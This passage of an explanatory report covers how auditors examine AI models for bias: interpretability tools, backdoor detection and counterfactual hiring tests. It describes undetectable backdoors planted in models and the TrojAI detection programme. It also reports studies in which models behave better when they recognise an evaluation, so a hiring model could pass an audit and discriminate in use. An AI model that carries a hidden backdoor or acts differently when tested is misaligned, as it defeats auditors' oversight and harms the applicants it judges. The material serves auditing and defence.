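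3. For every possible answer c, it turns each dial back by c and adds up the cosines. Leaving aside how heavily the network weights each dial, the score is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five speeds k

If c is right, all five angles are zero and their cosines are 1, so the score is 5, compared with about −2 if c is off by one. The dial with speed 14 would not separate these answers well by itself, because its cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.71 for its neighbour.

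The researchers found the sines and cosines in the weights, then tested the explanation by removing speeds from the network's outputs. Its answers got worse when they removed any of the five speeds and better when they removed all the others.

This is decompilation in the full sense, since a page of mathematics replaces thousands of weights. Yet such an explanation can reveal very little about the training data. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, but we cannot tell which ones from the formula, because it treats all pairs alike.

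Few tasks have a formula this neat. For language models, researchers have to find the parts first.

### Finding features

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that the analyst trains on the activations from one layer of the model. It turns the activations h into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and U, b, D and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. It is trained to make ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all the entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. There can be many more entries than neurons, which lets the method handle superposition. Researchers have trained an autoencoder with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active.

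The output is a catalogue of directions, each with the texts that activate it most. An analyst or a language model reads those texts and gives the entry a name, much as a reverse engineer renames `FUN_00130550`. The name is a guess until someone sets the entry to zero, or turns it up, and sees whether the output changes as expected. (Adding a direction in this way is also the idea behind the steering vectors that some bias auditors use.)

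The catalogue's entries depend on how the analyst builds it. In a bigger catalogue, an entry for cats may split into entries for Siamese and Persian cats. An entry for words that begin with "e" may not respond to "elephant", because another entry covers that word.

It's also hard to know whether the features are the right ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found only three of the directions, while another type found nearly all of them. In real models the true directions are unknown, so rebuilding the activations well is weak evidence that the features are correct. Chess allows a more realistic check because the position on the board is known. For a network trained on chess games, the best autoencoder scored 0.85 out of 1 at recovering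 the board, while simple classifiers trained to look for particular pieces on particular squares scored 0.98.

### From features to circuits

A list of features is like a list of variables. To see what the network does with them, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that produce some behaviour. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of that ability. But the circuits the researchers managed to interpret were smaller, and reproduced only about a fifth of the behaviour.

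*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this work for larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The team trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLP layers do instead of rebuilding their activations. Substituting the transcoder for those layers produces a replacement model made of features.

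For any one prompt, the team then builds an attribution graph. They add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They also hold fixed how much attention each token pays to the others. With those fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is simply

effect = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection between them

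and the effects on each feature add up to its input. A program then deletes the nodes that matter least. This typically makes the graph ten times smaller and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for outputting the first letter of each, which feed one for outputting "DAG". To check such graphs, the team suppressed or strengthened features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The two mostly agreed.

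The graph does not show why the model paid attention to those words. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added this information with a later method, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the basic method for popular open-weight models. The *circuit-tracer* software lets users draw a graph, set features to any value and see how the output changes.

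An attribution graph is closer to a log of one run of a program than to its source code. A graph for one job application might show a path from a woman's name to the answer "no", but the absence of such a path would be weak evidence about how the model would treat the next application.

### Splitting up the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations, to seek an account that holds across prompts. Early versions, such as the one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), worked on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version, VPD, to a language model with 67 million weights.

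VPD writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction in the activations (v) and writes to another (u). The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one token. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the parts a token doesn't need without changing the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and an average token needs 205 of them.

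The team's main example concerns gender. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. One group of parts carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and another encodes that "lost" is often followed by a word like "her" or "his". Removing a single part from the first group makes "his" the most likely next word. The team also found six parts that are enough to produce "his" after "The prince lost", and these still produced "his" when run on the princess sentence. They suggest that the model predicts the male pronoun by default unless something contradicts it. This would matter to an auditor, and the team found it from the weights without searching the training data.

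The same example shows how a convincing explanation can be wrong. Six parts are also enough to produce "her" after "The princess lost". With all the other parts switched off, the probability of "her" is 90%, higher than in the full model. With the others left on in random amounts, it is 97%. But when the team searched for the most damaging combination of other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.05%, so the six parts alone don't explain the full model's behavior. A version that withstands this test much better has 150 parts, and the team doesn't claim to understand all of them.

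The team also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would complete them as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked but had some side effects. Fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. The team also admits that they picked an easy case.

### How much of a model can these methods explain?

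Researchers can test an explanation of a model by replacing part of the model with it and measuring how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features raised the model's error to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computing power. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly all of their small model, keeping only the parts needed for each token (and, in some tests, random amounts of the rest). The resulting error matched that of models trained with between 8% and 27% of the computing power.

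These percentages make the drop in performance look larger than it is, because most of the improvement in training comes early. The small model's error rose only from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02. But a model picks up rarer and subtler patterns later in training, and a bias that affects only some applicants could well be one of them.

Another measure is how often the replacement predicts the same next word as the original model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model did so on 50% of prompts. This figure excludes easy prompts, where the original gave its top prediction a probability above 80%.

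A third measure uses the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) calculates how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through features without passing through an error node. The best design scored 62%. On average, about 90% of the influence on any one node came from nodes that weren't errors, but the losses compound over several steps. If a tenth is lost at each of five steps, about 59% remains.

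Features may not even be better than neurons for this purpose. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs from ordinary neurons. On graphs of a practical size, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than the neurons on the same measure, but another common type of transcoder did not.

The methods also require a lot of computing power. Training the Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. Parameter decomposition has not gone beyond models with about 100 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

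So an auditor can often find a mechanism that contributes to a behaviour and confirm its role by experiment, but none of these methods can rule out other mechanisms in a large model that have the same effect.

### Behaviour that nobody can find

Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle for networks than for binaries. A network with a fixed maximum input length always finishes its calculation, so in principle an auditor could try every input. In practice there are far too many, since even the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied accepts about 10^2,407 inputs of the maximum length. The useful question is whether there is always a shortcut that avoids trying them all.

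The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. In their scenario, a dishonest company trains a model for a client and adds a backdoor that lets it change the model's answer whenever it likes.

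If the client has only black-box access, the proof covers any kind of model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Even a client who could query both the honest and altered versions would need an infeasible amount of time to find an input on which they differ.

If the client has the weights, the proof is narrower. It covers certain simple networks in which some of the weights are random, and it assumes that no computer can efficiently solve particular mathematical problems, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. Under that assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from one that hasn't been altered. The proof doesn't extend to the large transformers behind chatbots. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, and gives no reason to think that bias from ordinary training on biased data would be as hard to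 detect.

In an April 2023 discussion of whether to distribute models with free software, one participant objected to models without training data because they could contain hidden backdoors, and linked to an article about this theorem. Tournier (2023), in *Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*, replied that retraining was not the answer, since it takes great expertise and any differences could be due to mistakes on either side. He wanted formal methods for verifying that the training had been done properly. The theorem supports him, because the backdoor in these simple networks stays undetectable even if the client has all the training data, so the client would need evidence about the training run.

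### What happened when people looked for backdoors

The largest practical test was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. Research teams wrote programs to detect trojans (another word for such backdoors) in finished models, and a public leaderboard compared the results. The organisers focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from somebody else and can't see the training data. Most outside auditors can't see it either.

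*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the trojan. It needs much more computing power, but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got bigger.

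Neither approach transferred easily. A detector for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took a lot of work. Removing a trojan without harming the rest of the model is still unsolved. So is detecting trojans in large language models, where triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend both testing the model and checking where it and its data came from.

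The teams also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. A model trained on images where most cows stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger. A hiring model that treats a woman's name as a sign of a weak candidate has learned the same kind of shortcut. According to the report, some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws, so they may also be useful for finding bias.

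### Binaries and weights compared

| | Compiled binary | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| What survives | Every instruction and constant, text that the program uses, names of imported functions | Every learned number, and usually the architecture |
| What is missing | Names, comments, most types, the original structure of the code | Any labels for what the numbers mean (there never were any), and most details of individual training examples |
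| Natural parts | Functions | No agreed answer: neurons, features or parts of the weights |
| Tools | Disassemblers, decompilers such as Ghidra and IDA Pro, AI agents | BTD and NeuroDeX for compiled networks, then sparse autoencoders, circuit-tracer and VPD |
| How to check a finding | Run the program on a chosen input, or recompile the recovered code and compare | Change a feature or a weight, run the model again and compare the result with the prediction |
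| Progress so far | The best agents fully solve most small test programs | Complete for a few tiny networks, partial for language models |
| Limit in theory | No procedure can decide every question about what programs do | Some networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient test |

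## Can bias be measured from a model's outputs alone?

Bias auditors can measure a model's bias by running it and comparing its outputs, without seeing the weights or the training corpus. Most work this way because nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden rule about, for example, women's names. Their results hold only for the kinds of input they tried, and usually don't show where the bias came from.

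### Changing only the name

The standard test is to change only the part of an input that marks a person's group, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated nationality, and compare the outcomes. In the toy hiring tool, this means keeping x₁ the same and switching x₂ from 0 to 1. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it shows what the model would have done if the same applicant had belonged to another group.

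Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, give the usual bias score, which is a difference between two averages:

Δ(A, B) = average outcome for group A − average outcome for group B

If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, each average is an interview rate. Suppose an auditor collects 4,000 similar CVs, puts men's names on a random half and women's names on the rest, and the tool invites 52% of the men and 48% of the women. The gap is 4 points. Some of it may be luck, since one half may have got the better CVs. The standard error, which is the typical size of that luck, is

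√(0.52 × 0.48 / 2,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 2,000) ≈ 1.6 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.9 to 7.1 points. The auditor can be fairly sure that the tool favours men, but can't tell whether the bias is small or large.

Small gaps take far more CVs to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point, with interview rates near 50%, the number needed in each group is

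n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as big takes four times as many CVs.

Giving the model every CV twice, once with each name, requires fewer decisions. Differences between CVs then cancel out, and only the pairs with different decisions affect the gap. If the 4-point gap came from 2,000 such pairs of CVs, with 100 where the tool invited only the man and 20 where it invited only the woman, the interval would shrink to about 2.9 to 5.1 points. The number of pairs needed for a 1-point gap is roughly 7.84 times the share of pairs with different decisions, divided by 0.01². That share was 5.8% for one model tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). At that rate, about 4,500 CVs would be enough, or 9,000 decisions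 instead of 78,000.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of this sort and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, an interval of 0.9 to 7.1 points overturns the presumption. If the law instead presumed a gap of 5 points and left the vendor to disprove it, the same result would not disprove it, because the interval includes 5.

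### Fourteen models screen CVs

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and made four pairs of applications for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which came from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". They set it to pick its most probable answer so that chance would not affect the decisions.

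The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, invited only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all the pairs, so the gap is 2.12 points. If the model had no overall preference, the 1,396 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

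If there were no real preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The gap was also slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists found by sending made-up applications to 108 large US companies.

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are weak once we allow for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap in either direction, and with this many pairs a gap as large as GPT-3.5's would almost certainly have shown up. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

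A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 15% of the pairs, but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which covers nearly a million CV summaries written by language models, also warns that changing the name on a CV can have rare but serious effects on individuals that group averages miss. To find out how many of the changes have to do with race, an auditor can also swap two names from the same group and count how often the decision changes anyway.

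### Models that pass the obvious questions

Many models do well when asked directly about a stereotype. GPT-4 largely refuses to agree that women are bad at managing people. It was also given a standard set of questions that lacked the information for an answer, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, and it correctly said so for 98% of them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a less direct test in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

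They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and psychologists time how quickly they do it. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. For a list of seven humanities subjects and seven sciences, with the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is

bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

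A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no overall association. In one reply, GPT-4 put "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after two humanities subjects and five sciences. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. One reply is weak evidence, but the researchers used more than 33,000 prompts on eight models and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

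Bai and colleagues then tested whether the associations showed up in decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones. A one-unit increase in the word score went with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. That figure probably overstates how well word lists predict behaviour in general, because GPT-4 produced the word list and made the decision in the same prompt, so the list was in its context when it decided. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the decisions to mirror the words.

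These hiring results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who tested newer models and found that they mostly favoured Black applicants. The two studies used different models, but they also asked different questions. Bai's team made GPT-4 divide two jobs between two people, and found less bias when it gave a yes or no about one person. The yes-or-no test is more relevant to an employer who screens CVs one at a time, and the two-person test is more relevant to one who uses a model to assign staff to roles.

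Later work makes the word scores harder to interpret. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some of the words are also ambiguous. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3 70B gave biased answers on 91% of association prompts that used the words "black" and "white", but on only 38.5% of those that used typical Black and White names. The model may often have read "black" as a colour, so a high score on that version of the test is weak evidence about how it would treat a Black applicant.

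### Judging a policy by who supports it

Auditors can use the same method to measure political slant by changing who supports a proposal instead of who applies for a job. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, wrote two dull policy proposals, one for a shared customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber attacks. He asked four models to rate them from 0 to 100 and changed only the country or bloc said to support them. In half the runs, he also asked for a short justification. The table gives the average ratings. The averages for the European Union were within four points of those for the United States.

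| Model | US, China, Russia: number only | US, China, Russia: with a justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5, 66.6, 63.2 | 82.2, 70.2, 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0, 54.5, 56.9 | 72.0, 53.9, 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0, 49.9, 36.2 | 85.0, 69.2, 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2, 84.8, 81.0 | 74.8, 61.5, 47.8 |

An auditor who asked DeepSeek only for numbers would find no significant difference between countries and miss the 27-point penalty for Russia that appears when the model is asked for reasons. Each combination of policy and country had only ten runs, so the values are rough, but a shift that large is unlikely to be noise. Chupilkin objects that the models take a government's record into account without being asked to, and that their answers don't show how much weight it gets. He doesn't call every such gap unfair, since a government's record may affect whether a shared system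 would work.

The user's nationality also affects the answers, but less consistently. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models discuss international conflicts, adding a line about the user's nationality moved between 12% and 33% of answers towards the user's country, depending on the model, and between 7% and 23% away from it. Only one model had a significant net shift, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed most of the effect.

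### What output tests miss

A gap measured in a model's outputs is direct evidence about the model, which is why Cen and Alur would start an audit there. Black-box tests can also be run before a model goes into use, and the same test works on models with quite different designs. But it is a mistake to treat the result as a fact about the model in general.

Small changes to the prompt can create or remove a gap between groups of applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs and told them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. When the prompt also named Meta as the employer and described its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when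 the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the applicant's race or gender, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. Comparing its decisions revealed a bias that reading its explanations would not have.

Widely used bias tests also rank the same models differently, as Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* One reason may be that tests treat refusals differently. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, leave refusals out of their bias score. When they asked GPT-5.4-mini to choose between groups for a role or a resource, it refused 23% of the time and followed the stereotype every time it did choose. On sentence completions, it refused less than 2% of the time and followed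 the stereotype in 57% of its answers. How the model's bias on the two tasks compares depends on whether a refusal counts as a fair answer.

Changing the name on a CV also leaves other clues in place. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college signals prestige and region as well as race, so this test alone can't show that race was the reason. But it does show that an auditor who swaps only names may miss bias triggered by other details in the CV.

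Some situations are hard to cover with a list of prompts. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests models as agents, which can take several steps before deciding. An agent might request extra documents from some applicants more often than from others, and a test with a single yes-or-no answer would not detect this.

Developers can also train a model to do well on the tests they expect, without fixing the underlying bias. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI vendor Enkrypt AI, found the strongest stereotyping on subjects with few published tests, such as caste. In one of their examples, a model won't choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar, a member of a lower caste, to lead a temple committee, but it fills in "Brahmin" when given the sentence "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred".

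A model may behave better because it recognises a test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number or, in the other version, below it. Most models' estimates leaned towards the result that would trigger the donation. When the researchers added that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank for almost every model they retested, and nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the most advanced models can often recognise an evaluation without being told. A hiring model could therefore pass an audit and discriminate in use, much as Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test, but without anyone having planned it. Auditors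 can reduce this risk by using prompts and CVs copied from the employer's real system.

Finally, a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it after an audit. Chupilkin says his estimates apply only to one prompt, one model version and one date. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. Downloadable weights solve this problem because the auditor can keep the file and check that an employer is still using the same one.

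### Does an auditor need the training data?

Measuring a bias does not require the training data. Gao and colleagues measured the gaps of 14 models without it, and looking only at the data might even have misled them. Researchers have generally assumed that models inherit their biases from the text used to train base models. An auditor who found stereotypes against Black people in that text might well have predicted GPT-3.5's gap, but would have got the direction wrong for most of the newer models.

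Explaining where a bias came from is harder, but an auditor can partly do so by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven pairs of open-weight models. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also repeated the questions with the countries' roles swapped. For each question they read the probabilities of the two possible answers, which requires grey-box access. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

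The chat model started out as the base model, so the later training must have produced the change. *Aligned but Blind* makes a similar comparison for Llama 3 70B. The chat version gave explicitly biased answers less often than the base version (8% against 50%), but gave biased answers more often on the association prompts with "black" and "white" (91% against 64%). Both versions learned from the same initial text, so that text alone can't explain the difference.

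Bladon and Bent's broader claim, that geopolitical bias originates in this later training, is less secure. A base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't bring out. The later training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from the developer's country, but a split of at least six to one, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries, found no sign that their biases followed the developer's country.

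Even a clear difference between two versions shows only the stage of training at which a bias appeared. Chat training usually involves example answers, human ratings and written rules. Finding out which of these made Qwen favour China would require the data from that stage, or new training runs that leave out parts of that stage.

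## What does access to a model's internals add to a bias evaluation?

An auditor with white-box access can find the model's internal representation of gender or race, change that instead of the name on a CV, and see whether the model's decisions change. Researchers have used this technique to find biases that simpler tests missed and to remove most of a bias in hiring decisions. But when researchers have hidden a behaviour in a model and asked an auditor to find it, black-box tools have usually worked best.

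### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter, because a model accepts far too many to test them all. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

A black-box audit has been compared to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. This comparison makes white-box access sound more informative than it is, because weights are much harder to read than source code. White-box access is more like having a binary that the auditor can run, disassemble and modify.

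Besides using gradients to search for failures, an auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model to bring out dormant behaviour, and study its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. As evidence that it doesn't, black-box tests can only provide examples in which it didn't. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views. But a classifier that succeeds shows only that the activations contain information about the user's politics, which the model may not use.

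Cen and Alur put more trust in outputs. They write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. Black-box tests also take less technical skill and don't depend on the architecture, whereas an auditor has to extract a new steering vector for each model. But Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than outputs.

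The two papers therefore differ mainly over how much access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access whenever the stakes justify more scrutiny, and suggest ways to provide it without leaking the weights, such as running the auditor's code on the developer's servers. Cen and Alur want auditors to work out what evidence a particular test needs and request only that. An auditor of an open-weight model already has the weights and only has to decide whether studying them is worth the effort.

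### An internal score that didn't predict behaviour

There is a good historical reason for caution. Before chatbots, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Researchers often measured bias in embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

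The test then compares the scores of male words such as "brother" with those of female words. If the male words score higher, the embeddings associate men with careers.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the WEAT score predicts bias in programs that use the embeddings. One program identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased program might link it to the nurse. Other programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The team made the embeddings more or less biased, trained a program on each version, and compared the program's errors with that version's WEAT score.

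Across hundreds of models, the correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions and absent or negative in most. Even for the pronoun program, where the test used the same kind of career words as WEAT, the correlation appeared with only one of the two types of embedding.

These embeddings are much simpler than a modern language model, so the result doesn't discredit newer internal measures. But it does mean an association stored inside a model is weak evidence of bias until somebody shows that it affects a decision.

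### Turning gender up and down

Cyberey and colleagues address this problem by measuring the model's decision itself while changing its activations. Their method uses a steering vector, which is a direction in the activations that represents a concept. An auditor would test a loan-assessment model for gender bias as follows.

1. Collect texts that vary in how masculine or feminine they are. The researchers used sentences by ChatGPT that reflect common gender stereotypes.
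2. Run the model on each text. Record the activations, and how strongly the model's output probabilities lean towards "female" or "male". Subtract the average activations for neutral texts, then average what remains, giving more weight to texts with a stronger lean. This produces one candidate vector per layer. A second set of texts serves to choose the best layer and set the vector's length.
3. Remove the applicant's gender from the loan application, or replace it with "unknown".
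4. While the model reads the application, move its activations to a neutral point, then add the gender vector back at strength λ:

   h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h is the list of activations, h₀ is the average for neutral texts, v is the gender vector, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The number ρ measures how far the application already leans towards one gender. The auditor repeats the procedure for 11 values of λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and fits a straight line to the decisions. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender, which the auditor compares with the largest value they are willing to accept.

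Suppose a layer has just two activations, one for qualifications and one for gender, and an anonymous job application produces h = (0.9, 0.4). The neutral value for gender is 0.1, so the application leans feminine by ρ = 0.3, perhaps because it mentions a netball club. Subtracting ρ gives the neutral point, (0.9, 0.1). If the gender vector has length 0.5, the activations become (0.9, −0.4) at the masculine end and (0.9, 0.6) at the feminine end. If the rest of the model is the toy neuron with weights 2.0 and −0.8, the chance of an interview falls from 89% at the masculine end to 79% at the feminine end. The slope is about −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

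### What steering found

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four tasks:

- In the court task, the model decides whether to convict a defendant, or whether to impose a life or death sentence. The only evidence is a sentence the defendant spoke, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English.
- In the credit task, it rates 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- In the admissions task, it decides whether a university should accept an applicant, given grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
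- In the medical task, it answers exam questions in which the patient's gender or ethnicity should make no difference.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these tasks, and three models specialised in law, finance and medicine. On admissions and medicine, both steering and black-box tests found little bias, with most gaps below one point. This is reassuring, since a method that found bias everywhere could not distinguish biased behaviour from unbiased behaviour.

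The table gives the bias in the predicted chance of a bad credit risk, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated women as safer than men. The steering figures are slopes and the others are differences between group averages, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. The researchers extracted two gender vectors for each model, from different sets of texts.

| Model | Steering, first and second vector | Gender stated in the application | Strongly gendered names |
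|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1, −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4, −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2, −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.7, −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

An auditor who only wrote "male" or "female" on the applications would have found almost no bias in Llama 3.1, and would have got the direction of the bias wrong for Fin-Llama3, the finance model. Steering suggested a larger bias in favour of women. Adding names to the applications confirmed it, so a better black-box test would have found the bias without access to the weights.

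For the name test, the last column uses only the names that are most exclusively male or female. When the researchers included slightly less one-sided names, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. Such a small change in how gendered the names are seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. Something else about the most one-sided names, such as how common they are, may have affected the ratings.

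The court results are harder to interpret. Steering Saul-7B, the legal model, towards the "Black" end raised its conviction rate by 19.7 points per unit of λ with one vector and by 4.6 with another. Changing the defendant's dialect shifted the rate by only 2.9 points. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than White ones. The other three models also convicted Black defendants less often in this test, by 6 to 14 points, yet steering these models towards "Black" raised convictions slightly.

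Cyberey and colleagues see the large disagreement between the two versions as evidence that black-box tests are unreliable, since the two steering vectors at least agree on the direction. Another explanation is that the models really react differently to a dialect and to the word "Black". If a court feeds transcripts to a model, an auditor should probably trust the dialect test most, since it resembles what the model would read. Agreement between the two vectors shows that the measurement is repeatable, but both could be measuring something that has little effect on real cases.

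### Is the vector only about gender?

A vector built from stereotyped sentences may also encode traits such as "caring" or "ambitious". If so, steering with it could change a loan decision because the applicant seems more cautious, rather than because she seems female.

Cyberey and colleagues ran two checks. First, they measured where people's names fall along the gender vector and compared this with US birth records. The correlation with the share of girls among babies given each name was between 0.70 and 0.82, so the vector does track gender. Second, they checked whether steering changed the influence of other facts in the application. They used the first-order Sobol' index, which for credit history, say, is

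S = variance of the average decision across different credit histories / total variance of the decisions

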